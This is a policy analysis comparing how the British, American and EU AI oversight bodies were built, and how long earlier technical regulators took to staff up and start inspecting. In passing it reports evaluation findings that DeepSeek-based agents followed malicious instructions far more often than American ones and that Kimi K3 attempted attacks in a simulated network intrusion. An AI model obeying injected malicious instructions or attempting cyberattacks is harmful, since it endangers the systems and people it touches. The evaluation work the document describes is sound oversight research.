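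The risk of losing access to models is real, though available figures suggest it is modest. Smith cites GovAI research which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so something else must have caused the delays there. The difference of four percentage points is a very rough estimate of how much tougher European rules affect releases, and it includes the effect of privacy and competition law. Losing a single release could still be serious if British companies needed that particular model to find flaws in their own software.

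Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather widen the institute's work than turn it into a regulator. They want it to help a private testing industry grow and to study how governments could verify what AI companies say. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff. That warning also applies to giving it legal powers, because researchers preparing court cases would have less time to build tests.

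### A small American institute and a powerful government

The US Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as Britain, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards and measurements. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024, less than a tenth of what the British taskforce had started with. If an employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

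The American institute signed access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In November it published its first pre-release test of a model, a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, conducted jointly with UK AISI. The American institute was then a year old, and UK AISI had published its first results six months earlier.

The change of administration then disrupted the US AI Safety Institute's work. President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. The institute's director left in February. In June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) and told it to concentrate on national security and foreign AI.

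US CAISI could still do useful work on models that anyone can download, because it needed nobody's permission to test them. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions.

The US government's influence over American labs grew sharply in 2026. In June Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until 1 July.

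Export controls usually restrict sales of goods such as weapons parts and advanced chips. In this case, according to Stan, the government barred Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. An online service can't easily check every customer's nationality, which may be why Anthropic had to withdraw the models from everyone.

American export-control law lets the Commerce Department restrict a product by sending the company a letter, and exempts such decisions from most of the usual rules on hearings and court review. The government therefore did not have to follow the kind of procedure that the Commission would.

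After that, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 simply because the administration asked it to. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies had previously chosen those customers themselves.

A White House official denied that the White House approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which is based on CNBC's reporting. Both accounts may be accurate, because a company that has just watched a competitor lose its best products for 19 days does not need a formal order. A Lawfare analysis in October called the arrangement a licensing system in practice.

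So a government with few testers can still stop a model within a day if it has enough power over the company, but it is much less able to decide when the model should return. To lift a ban for good reasons, officials need to know which ability worried them, which safeguard would be sufficient and whether the company has installed it. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of its testing framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much technical work went into imposing or lifting the June ban.

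This secrecy also makes it hard for companies to plan under the American approach. A lab can get some idea of what the Commission expects by reading the AI Act and the Code of Practice, but it has to use earlier decisions and private conversations to guess what American officials expect. Those officials can also change their minds quickly, as they did over access for UK AISI.

On 9 October the US administration's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, The Straits Times reported. That brings the United States a little closer to the European rules, although a task force statement is weaker than a statute.

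### South Korea, New York and the EU's member states

South Korea opened an AI safety institute in November 2024 and brought a general AI law into force 14 months later, on 22 January 2026. The law's main safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The highest fine is KRW 30 million, or less than EUR 20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

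The fine under South Korea's AI law is trivial for a large AI company, so the law's effect will depend on publicity and on the company's wish to stay on good terms with the government. The delay in enforcement gives officials time to learn how to apply the rules, much like the EU's first year without enforcement. South Korea did at least open its testing institute before the law took effect.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI developers, in December 2025. The version she agreed with legislators requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so the state gave itself a year to prepare.

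New York put the new oversight office inside its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The department has examiners and lawyers experienced in getting answers from reluctant large companies, but it has no tradition of testing AI models. The office can probably start with a small staff because it can do its main tasks, assessing large developers and publishing annual reports, mostly from documents.

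The EU's member states have a simpler job than any of these bodies, and most started it late. They had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that supervise most AI systems and to give the Commission a single contact point. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had notified one, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), which cites a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

The delay in the other 19 countries must have come from national politics and administration, such as disputes over which ministry should be in charge, because naming a contact point does not require virologists or isolated computer networks. Some of those countries may have chosen an authority without telling the Commission. The delay doesn't stop the AI Office from inspecting models, but it leaves some companies without a clear national supervisor for the products they build on those models. It may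 also bring the Office more questions that a national authority should answer.

### Testers without powers, powers without testers

Britain, the United States and the EU began at almost the same time and now have very different strengths.

| | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023, from a taskforce announced in April | November 2023 | January 2024 |
| Money | GBP 66 million a year | Up to $10 million in 2024 | EUR 46.5 million, according to Transformer |
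| Technical staff | Over 30 (May 2024), about 90 (August 2025), over 100 (October 2026) | At most about 40 on its 2024 budget (estimate) | 38 in the AI Safety unit, not all technical (July 2026) |
| Access to models | Voluntary, often before release | Voluntary, with strong government pressure since June 2026 | Compulsory once a model is on the EU market |
| Power to stop a model | None | None of its own, but the Commerce Department can use export controls | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
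| First evaluation | Testing from November 2023, results in May 2024 | Results in November 2024, with UK AISI | None announced by early December 2026 |

Under the definition of accountability used in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), an overseer must be able to see what a company does, make it justify itself and impose consequences. UK AISI is good at seeing what labs do as long as they cooperate, but it can't make them justify themselves or impose consequences. The US government can impose consequences almost at once, but it has built much less capacity to see what companies do, and little of its reasoning is public.

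The AI Office has legal powers for all three but has trouble with the first. According to 高, Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. The Office's powers had not yet taken effect then, however.

A shortage of testers takes longer to fix than a shortage of legal powers. The EU widened the AI Office's powers in eight months with the Omnibus, and the British government could draft its cyber amendment within weeks of the summer's incidents. UK AISI needed about two years to grow from one researcher to 90, even with money and rules that few public bodies have.

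That supports starting with the testers, as Britain did. Their results also help legislators write sensible rules. If Parliament now gave UK AISI a right of access, the institute would already know what to ask for. The Commission received such a right in August 2026 but still has to recruit many of the people who would use it.

But a government that waits too long to add powers depends on other people's decisions. In September 2026, UK AISI had over 100 experts, a secure testing platform and three years of experience, yet a White House request was enough to keep it from testing new American models. A right of access might not have changed the outcome, but it would have given the companies a reason to argue with Washington.

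Narayan defended the British approach by comparing it to the history of factory inspection. In the early nineteenth century, Parliament passed laws to protect children in factories, but the laws achieved little because nobody could enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan argued that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws, and the AI Office's first years support that argument.

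The comparison is less flattering to Britain than Narayan suggested, because the 1833 law also gave the four inspectors the right to enter any mill while it was working. UK AISI has far more experts, but it still needs AI companies to agree to give it access.

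## How long technical regulators in other fields took

Most new technical regulators carry out their first inspection sooner than the AI Office has. The American board that oversees auditors began inspecting 11 months after Congress passed its founding law. Europe's aviation safety agency issued its first design certificate after 17 months, when it had hardly any technical staff of its own. By early December 2026, 30 months after the EU adopted the AI Act, the AI Office had not announced any model evaluations.

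Six regulators make a useful comparison, because each has to judge technical work that companies know better than officials do:

- The European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the largest euro-area banks since 2014.
- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States.
- The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs.
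- The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) registers chemicals and checks the safety data that companies submit.
- Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act against websites and apps.
- The Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) will supervise some of the EU's riskiest financial firms.

The table counts months from the adoption of each law. "Powers began" is the date when the main rules started to bind companies, or when direct supervision started.

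| Regulator | Law adopted | Doors opened | Powers began | First inspection or approval | First contested decision | Planned staff reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | October 2013 | Existing body | 13 | 12 | 12 | 26 (96% of posts) |
| PCAOB | July 2002 | 6 | 15 | 11 | 97 (ruling on first appeal) | About 34 (first target, 300) |
| EASA | July 2002 | 7 | 14 | 17 | – | Not by 53 (84% of posts) |
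| ECHA | December 2006 | 6 | 18 | 24 to 36 | 37 | About 48 (over 400) |
| Ofcom | October 2023 | Existing body | 17 | 18 | 24 | 14 (plan, about 450) |
| AMLA | May 2024 | 14 | 44 (plan) | 44 (plan) | – | By 43 (plan, 432) |
| AI Office | June 2024 | 0 | 26 | None announced by 30 | None by 30 | 24 (140) |

AMLA has no firms to supervise yet, so nobody can contest its supervision. EASA's first contested decision is not clearly documented.

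The AI Office looks good in the last column, but only because its target was small and included people who do not enforce anything. Most of the other regulators needed far more staff:

| Regulator | Staff around the time powers began | Later staff |
|---|---|---|
| ECB | About 910 (end of 2014) | 96% of approved posts filled (end of 2015) |
| PCAOB | About 120 (end of 2003) | 262 (start of 2005), 427 (end of 2005), 480 (end of 2006) |
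| EASA | 17 (2003) | 150 (September 2005), 309 (2006) |
| ECHA | About 200 (end of 2008) | Over 400 (end of 2010) |
| Ofcom | About 450 (plan) | – |
| AMLA | 432 (plan); 120 hired by early 2026 | – |
| AI Office | 145, including 72 in the enforcement units | About 112 in the enforcement units (plan for end of 2027) |

### Borrowed inspectors

EU leaders agreed in June 2012, during the euro crisis, to put the ECB in charge of supervising large banks. The law followed in October 2013, and the ECB began supervising them 13 months later. The European Court of Auditors' 2016 audit of the new system, *Single Supervisory Mechanism*, judged the recruitment effective given how little time there was. The ECB advertised 113 times and received 25,000 applications. It had filled about 85% of 1,073 posts by the end of 2014 and about 96% of its approved posts a year later.

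Even so, most of the people supervising the banks worked for national authorities. A joint team of ECB and national officials supervises each large bank. In March 2016 these teams had the equivalent of 455 full-time people from the ECB and 846 from national authorities, about ten for each of the 129 banking groups. On-site inspections depended even more on national staff. Of the 235 inspections up to October 2015, the ECB's central inspection team led only 29, and the ECB supplied 8% of the inspectors.

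In the year before it took over bank supervision, the ECB reviewed the balance sheets of 130 banks with the national authorities, private auditors and consultants. It published the results nine days before its supervision began. The first legal challenge came at about the same time, in autumn 2014, when L-Bank, a German state development bank, objected to being classed as important enough for ECB supervision. L-Bank finally lost in the Court of Justice in 2019.

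Relying on national staff let the ECB start supervision on time but gave it little control over its own workforce. National authorities could move their people to other work at any time. The number of staff they offered fell from 1,005 to 834 before supervision began, partly because the first figure included people with other jobs. Some of their representatives later said they had never promised anything. The ECB had also based its staffing estimates on how many people national supervisors had used before, although the new system was more demanding. Four months after supervision began, two ECB departments asked for 117 more posts.

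The joint teams requested 576 inspections in 2015, and the ECB approved 250. It considered some of the others unjustified and lacked the staff for the rest. The ECB estimated that it had about 60% as much capacity per bank for day-to-day supervision as American supervisors had. The auditors' account is incomplete because the ECB refused to show them many of the documents they asked for, including inspection reports.

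EASA relied on borrowed experts even more heavily. It became legally responsible for certifying aircraft designs on 28 September 2003. EASA (2004) admitted in its first activity report that it had no technical experts of its own at that point. The European Parliament's *2003 discharge* (2004), a summary of the agency's accounts, lists 80 authorised posts and 17 people in place.

EASA's director wrote to the national aviation authorities and to the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), the association of national regulators that EASA was replacing. He assigned them the technical work for four months and kept the final decisions for himself. This allowed EASA to issue its first type certificate, which approves the design of an aircraft or engine, on 11 December. By the end of the year, it had issued 2,135 approvals.

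Three-quarters of those approvals were for smaller modifications. The task force EASA had set up to handle such requests started with one person and grew to three. The total averages about 25 modifications per working day, so three people could have done little more than confirm that a national authority had examined each one.

EASA also drew its rules from the JAA's existing technical codes, which one lawyer, later three, turned into EU law. It published the drafts in June 2003 and received 2,714 comments by mid-July through the JAA's consultation system. It sent the final versions to the Commission on 1 September, four weeks before the deadline.

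The agency then built up its own expertise while the national authorities kept the work going. About 100 people joined in 2004, according to EASA's *Work Programme 2005*, and the agency gradually took over certification tasks from the national authorities. *EASA after two years operation reaching cruise level* (Goudou, 2005) put the staff at 150 by September 2005. Figures from the European Parliament (2007) show 309 people for 2006, but the number of planned posts had also grown, and only 276 of the 328 were filled.

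EASA's main problem was a funding shortfall. In 2006 its certification work cost about EUR 48 million but brought in about EUR 35 million in fees, according to the European Parliament's summary of an audit. FlightGlobal's *Safety agency faces significant shake-up in 2007* (2006) reported that EASA had warned of a fourfold rise in its hourly rates. Aircraft makers reacted angrily, and the EU had to help cover the shortfall.

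### Inspectors from the profession they inspect

The PCAOB had no government inspectors to borrow because American auditors had regulated themselves until accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The new board's first chairman, William Webster, resigned that November over his role at a company that had fired its auditors. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, also lost his job over the controversy.

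The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board opened in January 2003 and wanted to inspect the four largest audit firms within the year. George Diacont, who ran the inspection division, said he had "to build a plane while I am flying it", according to the SEC Historical Society. He hired former audit partners, who spent days working out what an inspection should cover. By September they had recruited 20 inspectors to examine 16 audits, four at each firm.

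The board could start this early because it kept the first inspections small and carried them out with the firms' consent, months before the firms had to register. Inspectors also had something to measure an audit against, because the board had adopted the profession's existing auditing standards as interim rules in April 2003. According to *The First 500 Days*, a May 2004 speech by a PCAOB board member, the inspectors averaged 12 years of auditing experience and their team leaders 22.

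The number of inspections then grew quickly. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB critiques its own work*, the board inspected four firms in 2003 and 99 in 2004, and planned to inspect 284 in 2005. It had hoped to inspect more in 2004, since the speech in May that year mentioned about 150 firms besides the Big Four.

The board had enough money. The Treasury lent it $20 million to start, and fees from listed companies replaced the loan within a year. The board could pay salaries comparable to those in the private sector, and its professional staff earned an average of $168,180 in 2004, according to PCAOB's *Responses to Questions posed by Commissioner Atkins* (2005). The board opened offices across the country partly so that experienced auditors would not have to move to Washington.

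The PCAOB missed its hiring targets in 2003 and 2004. In January 2003 it expected to have about 200 employees by December and eventually up to 300, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Four Top Accounting Watchdog's List*. It hired 126 people that year and lost four. The PCAOB's *Board Approves Revised 2005 Budget* (2004) shows it starting 2005 with 262 people, when it had forecast 300. The board warned that it might have to reconsider its pay because the market for skilled auditors was tight. The law that created the board probably made the market tighter by requiring companies to buy more audit work.

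The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, had so much trouble spending its money that it cut its fees by nearly 20% for 2006 (Accounting Today's *A leaner PCAOB* (2005)). In November 2007, more than five years after the law that created the board, its chairman said it was "in sight of reaching full maturity" (PCAOB's *Statement on Approval of 2008 Budget* (2007)).

Results took much longer than inspections. The board published its reports on the first four firms in August 2004, 25 months after the law passed, and later reports often took close to a year. It brought its first disciplinary case in May 2005, against a small New York firm that had obstructed an inspection. The first case against a Big Four firm came in December 2007, when Deloitte paid $1 million without admitting the board's findings (Hamilton 2007, *PCAOB Censures Big Four Audit Firm for First Time*). The SEC didn't rule on a fully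 litigated appeal until August 2010. The law keeps most disciplinary hearings secret until the case is over, so firms may have been contesting the board's charges well before 2010.

Recruiting from the firms also caused a problem that took years to appear. In January 2018 American prosecutors charged six people over leaks to the audit firm KPMG. Former PCAOB employees had passed on confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and KPMG staff used the lists to review those audits in advance. The AI Office's private tests could leak in the same way.

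### Preparation before the powers

ECHA had the longest preparation of the EU bodies. The Commission proposed the REACH chemicals law in October 2003, and while Parliament and the Council negotiated, the Commission's scientists wrote guidance and software for the future agency. ECHA opened in Helsinki in June 2007, and Commission officials ran it at first. It had about 100 staff by the end of that year, about 200 a year later, and more than 400 by the end of 2010. It hired chemists and toxicologists, who already had internationally agreed methods for testing whether a substance is toxic.

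ECHA's first problem was the number of notifications it received. Between June and December 2008, companies had to notify it of the chemicals they planned to register. They sent about 2.7 million notifications, roughly 15 times as many as expected, and ECHA's website had trouble handling them. The registrations themselves involved more work, but legislators had spread them out. Companies had until November 2010 to register the most hazardous chemicals and those they made in the largest quantities, and until 2013 or 2018 for most others. ECHA finished its first detailed checks of registrations in 2009. In January 2010, chemical companies went to court over its decision to treat acrylamide as a substance of very high concern.

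The second problem, poor data quality, is more relevant to AI. Under REACH, companies assess their own chemicals and ECHA reviews their files, much as providers test their own models under the AI Act. ECHA initially had to check only 5% of the files in detail. In 2015 German government scientists found that more than half of the files they examined for high-volume chemicals failed to meet at least one requirement. The EU later raised the minimum to 20%. ECHA had therefore met its deadlines for years while accepting much poor data. An AI Office that mostly reads companies' documents could also look productive while accepting poor data.

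Ofcom began preparing even earlier relative to its law. The British government said in February 2020 that it intended to make Ofcom the online-safety regulator, and from November 2020 Ofcom gained experience by supervising video-sharing platforms based in Britain. When the Online Safety Act passed in October 2023, nearly 350 people at Ofcom were already working on it, including some from companies such as Google and Meta. Ofcom planned to add another 100 in 2024. It could pay for this before any platform owed it a fee because the government let it keep some of its income from radio-spectrum licences.

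Even with that head start, Ofcom could not enforce the main duties until March 2025. It first had to write codes explaining what platforms should do about illegal content, and moving from first drafts to final versions took 13 months. No settled method existed for judging whether a social network manages its risks well. Campaigners criticised the codes as too cautious. After a legal challenge from the foundation behind Wikipedia, Ofcom postponed its register of the largest services, which have extra duties, by about a year.

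Enforcement began with the easier cases, as it had under the DSA. Ofcom opened its first investigation under the new duties in April 2025, into an online suicide forum. In October it fined the message board 4chan GBP 20,000 for ignoring requests for information. 4chan, which is based in the United States, refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. In January 2026 Ofcom began investigating X, a much larger service, over sexualised images that users had made with the chatbot Grok.

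### AMLA's long timetable

AMLA is the slowest of the six, mostly because legislators planned it that way. They adopted the law creating it in May 2024 and gave it until 2028 to start direct supervision. The EU's common rules against money laundering apply to most firms only from July 2027, so before then AMLA would have to inspect banks under 27 different sets of national rules.

AMLA spent much of 2025 setting itself up. It leased offices in Frankfurt and took over related work from the European Banking Authority, and its chair visited all 27 member states (AMLA, 2026). Cyprus Mail's *Europe's anti money laundering body set to be fully operational in 2028* (2026) reported that AMLA had met its first target by hiring 120 of a planned 432 people. A senior Commission official expected it to be fully staffed by 2027 (O'Donoghue, *EU's financial services chief Berrigan says AMLA 'fully staffed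 by 2027'*). To reach 432 by the end of 2027, it would have to hire about 14 people a month from early 2026, up from about ten a month in 2025.

The rest of the timetable leaves time for each step. AMLA planned to settle its method for ranking firms by risk in 2026 and will choose 40 of them in 2027. According to *AMLA to deploy 200 supervisors for direct oversight, Szego says* (Boffa, 2026), it will then assign 200 people to those firms. They will work in joint teams with national officials, as the ECB's supervisors do. That is five people per firm, about half the size of the ECB's teams. Nothing serious seems to have gone wrong so far, but AMLA has not yet done the hard part. If recruitment slips in 2027, national authorities will have to supply more of the staff, and AMLA may then have as little control over them as the ECB had.

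### Which explanations hold up

The legislators' timetable largely determines when a regulator first inspects anything. ECHA could not check files that companies had not yet submitted, and AMLA has to wait for the common rules. The more interesting question is why some regulators were ready on the date they were given. Six possible explanations are easy to compare, though several of these ratings are matters of judgement:

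| Advantage | ECB | PCAOB | EASA | ECHA | Ofcom | AMLA | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing profession to recruit from | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Staff or work from older bodies | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Settled methods | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Secure funding | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Preparation before the law passed | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
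| Gradual start | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |

Borrowing staff seems to have the largest effect on speed. EASA could not have recruited enough certification experts in the 14 months it had, and without national officials the ECB would have had only about a third of its bank teams. The drawback is weaker control, and in EASA's case probably very limited checking at first.

An existing profession also helps a new regulator start early with a small staff, but it doesn't solve the problem of hiring at scale. Within months, the PCAOB found 20 people who could inspect an audit, because thousands of Americans already knew what a good audit looks like. Finding the next 200 took years because the audit firms wanted the same people.

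Settled methods matter at least as much. The PCAOB adopted existing auditing standards three months after opening, and EASA turned existing aviation codes into law in about eight months. Ofcom had no existing standards to start from and needed 13 months for its first codes, despite having 350 people. But good testing methods did not stop companies from submitting poor files to ECHA.

Funding explains little about how these regulators started. EASA began on time and then had a large deficit, while the PCAOB had more money than it could spend and still lacked inspectors. The Single Resolution Board, which prepares plans for failing banks in the euro area, is a similar case. Banks fund it, yet it was short of skilled staff from the beginning, and EU auditors found that this had delayed all of its work, Eunews reported. A regulator needs secure funding to pay its staff, but extra money does little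 if the specialists are not available.

Early preparation and a gradual start seem to partly substitute for borrowed staff. The PCAOB had almost no time to prepare, so it started by inspecting four firms. Ofcom had to regulate more than 100,000 services, so it needed years of preparation. The ECB had more than 800 national officials, but neither a small first group of banks nor a long wait after the law passed. None of the six regulators managed a quick start without at least one of these three advantages.

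Several of the regulators that started quickly had also practised before their main duties began, when mistakes mattered less. The ECB reviewed banks' balance sheets, the PCAOB inspected audit firms that had agreed to it, and Ofcom supervised video platforms under an older law.

### Where the AI Office stands

The AI Office lacks the advantages that helped the other regulators most. Few people have tested frontier models, and many of them work for the companies the Office supervises. National authorities have no teams of model testers to lend. Testing methods are still changing, so the Office cannot adopt a proven rulebook as EASA did. Its new posts also depend on yearly budget decisions.

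UK AISI is the closest equivalent to an older body with trained inspectors, but it belongs to a government outside the EU. The Office's contractors do some of the work such inspectors would do. They are more like the consultants who helped the ECB review the banks than the hundreds of national officials who continued the work afterward.

The Office's best advantage is that only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. It can begin with two or three of them, as the PCAOB began with the Big Four. The PCAOB needed 20 inspectors for its first 16 audits, and the AI Safety unit has 38 people. An audit is much easier to inspect than a frontier model, but the comparison at least suggests that the unit is large enough for a modest first round.

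The AI Office is not large enough to do much more. Its two enforcement units had 72 people when its powers began, and it sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies. That is at most 2.4 people per company, compared with five at AMLA and ten at the ECB. The leading labs need a great deal of attention, though many of the other companies need little.

The Office also had time to prepare, since it opened at about the time the AI Act was adopted, 26 months before its powers began. The ECB had about half as long. But the Office's staff had to spend much of that time writing rules, and they had difficulty getting access to some of the models they might have practised on. The Office would probably have learned a good deal about its own weaknesses from even one voluntary inspection in 2025.

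EU staff rules are a common excuse for slow hiring, and they do slow it, but AMLA's recruitment suggests that they allow faster growth than the AI Office has achieved. Both bodies recruit under broadly the same rules, including those on citizenship, yet AMLA hired about ten people a month in 2025, while the AI Office grew by about four a month in its best period. AMLA had more posts to fill and a larger profession to draw on. As an agency, it can also offer many recruits a contract that may become permanent, while the AI Office's latest posts end after six years at most.

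### Limits of the comparison

Six cases can't prove that any one factor makes a regulator faster to build. Where a profession exists, it usually also has written standards and an older body that employs inspectors, so it is hard to tell which of the three saved time.

None of the six regulators has failed yet, which makes the record look better than it should. A comparison that starts when a law is adopted leaves out every proposed regulator that never got one. In December 2018, for example, a government review recommended that Britain replace its audit regulator with a stronger one, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority. The government accepted the idea, but seven years later Parliament had still not passed the law. The comparison also leaves out the negotiations before a law is adopted, which took almost three years for AMLA.

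"Operational" also means different things for different regulators. EASA was operational when it could sign certificates that others had prepared, and Ofcom when platforms had to obey its codes. Companies want type certificates, so they help the regulator finish quickly, but they resist fines. If a regulator counted as operational only once it had published a finding based on its own inspection, the PCAOB would have taken 25 months instead of 11, and EASA's date would be later than December 2003.

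The most serious limit of this comparison is that none of the six regulators had to inspect something as new as a frontier model. Ofcom comes closest, because nobody had a proven way to judge the safety of a social network. It took five years to go from being selected as the online safety regulator to having its first enforceable duties. The AI Office, which regulates a faster-changing technology, had just over two years between its opening and its first powers.

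## Which delays can be shortened

A country that passes an AI law today and has no model testers would probably need about two and a half years to finish its first evaluation of a frontier model, and another year to reach a decision that the company contests. With money ready and quick hiring, it could do both in 20 months. At the pace of the slowest examples, both would take more than five and a half years.

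### One schedule at three speeds

These totals are sums of intervals from the EU, Britain and other regulators. Each total starts when the legislature adopts the law. A "contested decision" here means an order or fine that the company disputes and that rests on the regulator's own evaluation.

| Stage | Has to wait for | Fast (months) | Middle (months) | Slow (months) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Budget | Law | 0 | 6 | 12 |
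| Recruitment | Budget | 7 | 12 | 13 |
| Training | Recruitment | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Contracts, tests and secure equipment | Budget (runs alongside recruitment and training) | 7 | 17 | 17 |
| First document requests | Legal powers and a few lawyers (runs alongside the rest) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First own evaluation | Trained staff and tests | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| First contested decision | Evaluation | 7 | 12 | 24 |
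| **Total** | | **20** | **42** | **67** |

In the fast case, the money is available from the start, as it was for the British taskforce. In the middle case, the law passes halfway through a budget year. The figure for the slow case is the time between the Commission's request for 38 posts and the vote on the 2027 budget.

Britain took seven months to go from announcing the money to running its first tests, including hiring, training and preparing the tests. UK AISI hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and early February 2024. The middle figure for recruitment is one year, based on the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, which hired 126 people in its first year. The slow figure is 13 months, the time the Commission expects to need after the budget vote to fill the last of its latest posts. As assumed earlier, training takes six months for people who have tested models before and a year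 for others.

The 17 months for contracts and tests is the estimated time between the announcement of the EU's tender and the first new tests. The six months for the first evaluation is how long Britain took between starting its tests and publishing the results.

The legal stage is the hardest to estimate. Ofcom fined 4chan seven months after gaining its powers, but that fine was for ignoring questions, and a case built on a technical test would probably take longer. The Commission's case against X took 24 months. The middle estimate of 12 months combines the seven months the Commission took to send X its preliminary findings with an assumed five months for the reply and the final decision.

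Recruiting and training staff is the longest stage in the middle and slow cases, taking 18 of the 42 months and 25 of the 67 months respectively. In the fast case, it takes seven months, the same as the legal stage. Speeding up hiring alone would save only one month in the middle case, because the tests are ready just a month before the staff.

The start date of a regulator's legal powers matters most when the regulator is otherwise quick to set up. The AI Act left 26 months between its adoption and the start of the Office's powers. The same gap would add 19 months to the fast case, two months to the middle case and nothing to the slow case, because the evaluators in the slow case are not ready until month 37.

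The AI Office had not announced an evaluation by December 2026, its 30th month. In the middle case, a regulator would have just finished its first evaluation by then.

### What each shortcut saves

The savings below are rough estimates for the first evaluation in the middle case, which takes 30 months. The "with shared tests" column assumes that another country lends its tests and that the regulator can run them securely eight months, rather than 17, after getting its budget.

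| Shortcut | Months saved alone | Months saved with shared tests | Main cost |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Starting a year before the law passes | 12 | 12 | The law may change |
| Special pay and open nationality | 1 | 5 | Resentment over pay, security checks |
| Secondments | 1 | 10 | The lender can take its people back |
| Starting with five developers | 1 | 6 | Dangerous models from other companies |
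| Sharing tests | 0 | – | Dependence on other governments |
| Relying on company reports | 0 | 0 | Claims that nobody has checked |
| AI-run evaluations | 6 | 6 | Mistakes that nobody notices |

### Hiring early, paying more and borrowing people

Starting early saves the most time because every later stage can then happen sooner. Ofcom had nearly 350 people working on online safety when the UK's Online Safety Act passed. Employing 30 evaluators a year early would cost about EUR 3 million, based on the Commission's average cost for contract staff.

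Hiring staff before a law is final risks preparing them for the wrong law. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so a team hired then would have trained for a different job. Britain avoided most of this risk by starting with a research institute, whose testers are useful whatever the law requires.

Better pay would help with recruitment, and the gap is large. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, compared base salaries for technical staff:

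| Employer | Base salary (US dollars) |
|---|---:|
| EU AI Office | 52,000 to 109,000 |
| UK AISI | 126,000 to 175,000 |
| METR | 200,000 to 340,000 |
| Leading AI companies in Europe | 241,000 to 422,000, with some above 724,000 |

Paying 30 evaluators at the top of METR's salary range would cost $10.2 million a year, compared with $3.3 million at the top of the AI Office's. The extra $6.9 million is small for a government, though other civil servants would notice the higher salaries. If higher pay and hiring people of any nationality cut recruitment from 12 months to seven, the regulator would save five months, provided its tests were also ready by then.

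Higher pay mostly moves specialists from one employer to another. METR has only 30 staff, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, so a regulator that hired 30 testers from such organisations could leave its own contractors without staff. Accepting foreign applicants gives any one country more specialists to choose from, but it works less well for tests that involve secret information about weapons, because those jobs need a security clearance.

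Secondments could be quicker than either. The UK and US AI safety institutes agreed in April 2024 to make exchanges of experts possible, according to AISI. If ten experienced testers arrived on loan three months after the budget and brought their tests with them, the regulator could start evaluating models ten months earlier. But ten people could be nearly a tenth of UK AISI's technical staff, so it would have good reason to refuse. The ECB also found that authorities can move people they lend to other work at any time.

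AI companies could also lend staff to the regulator, and these people would know the models best. But they could not inspect their own employer, and probably not its main competitors either.

### Starting with five developers

A regulator that fully inspected one model a year from each of five developers would need about 15 evaluators, half as many as it would need to inspect 20 models. If hiring half as many people takes half as long, the regulator saves six months once it has tests.

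In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that the EU's rules already depend in practice on the leading companies being few and known to the authorities. This would stop working if companies learned to improve models without enormous training runs, because many more could then reach the frontier.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows the risk. UK AISI and US CAISI tested it in July 2026 and found it well behind the best American models on cyber tasks, but it still completed The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company, in one of ten attempts. CAISI (2026) reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot planned to publish the weights 11 days after releasing the model, and no regulator can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

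A short test for everyone else would reduce this risk. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that INESIA, the French AI evaluation institute, recommends starting with light tests when resources are scarce, to see whether deeper testing is worthwhile.

### Sharing tests between countries

The AI Office got some practice in testing AI a year before its powers began, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network was founded in November 2024 and has ten members, including the EU, Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya. By July 2025 it had run three joint testing exercises. The Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests for AI agents in the third, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). However,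 an exercise among friendly institutes is much easier than inspecting a reluctant company.

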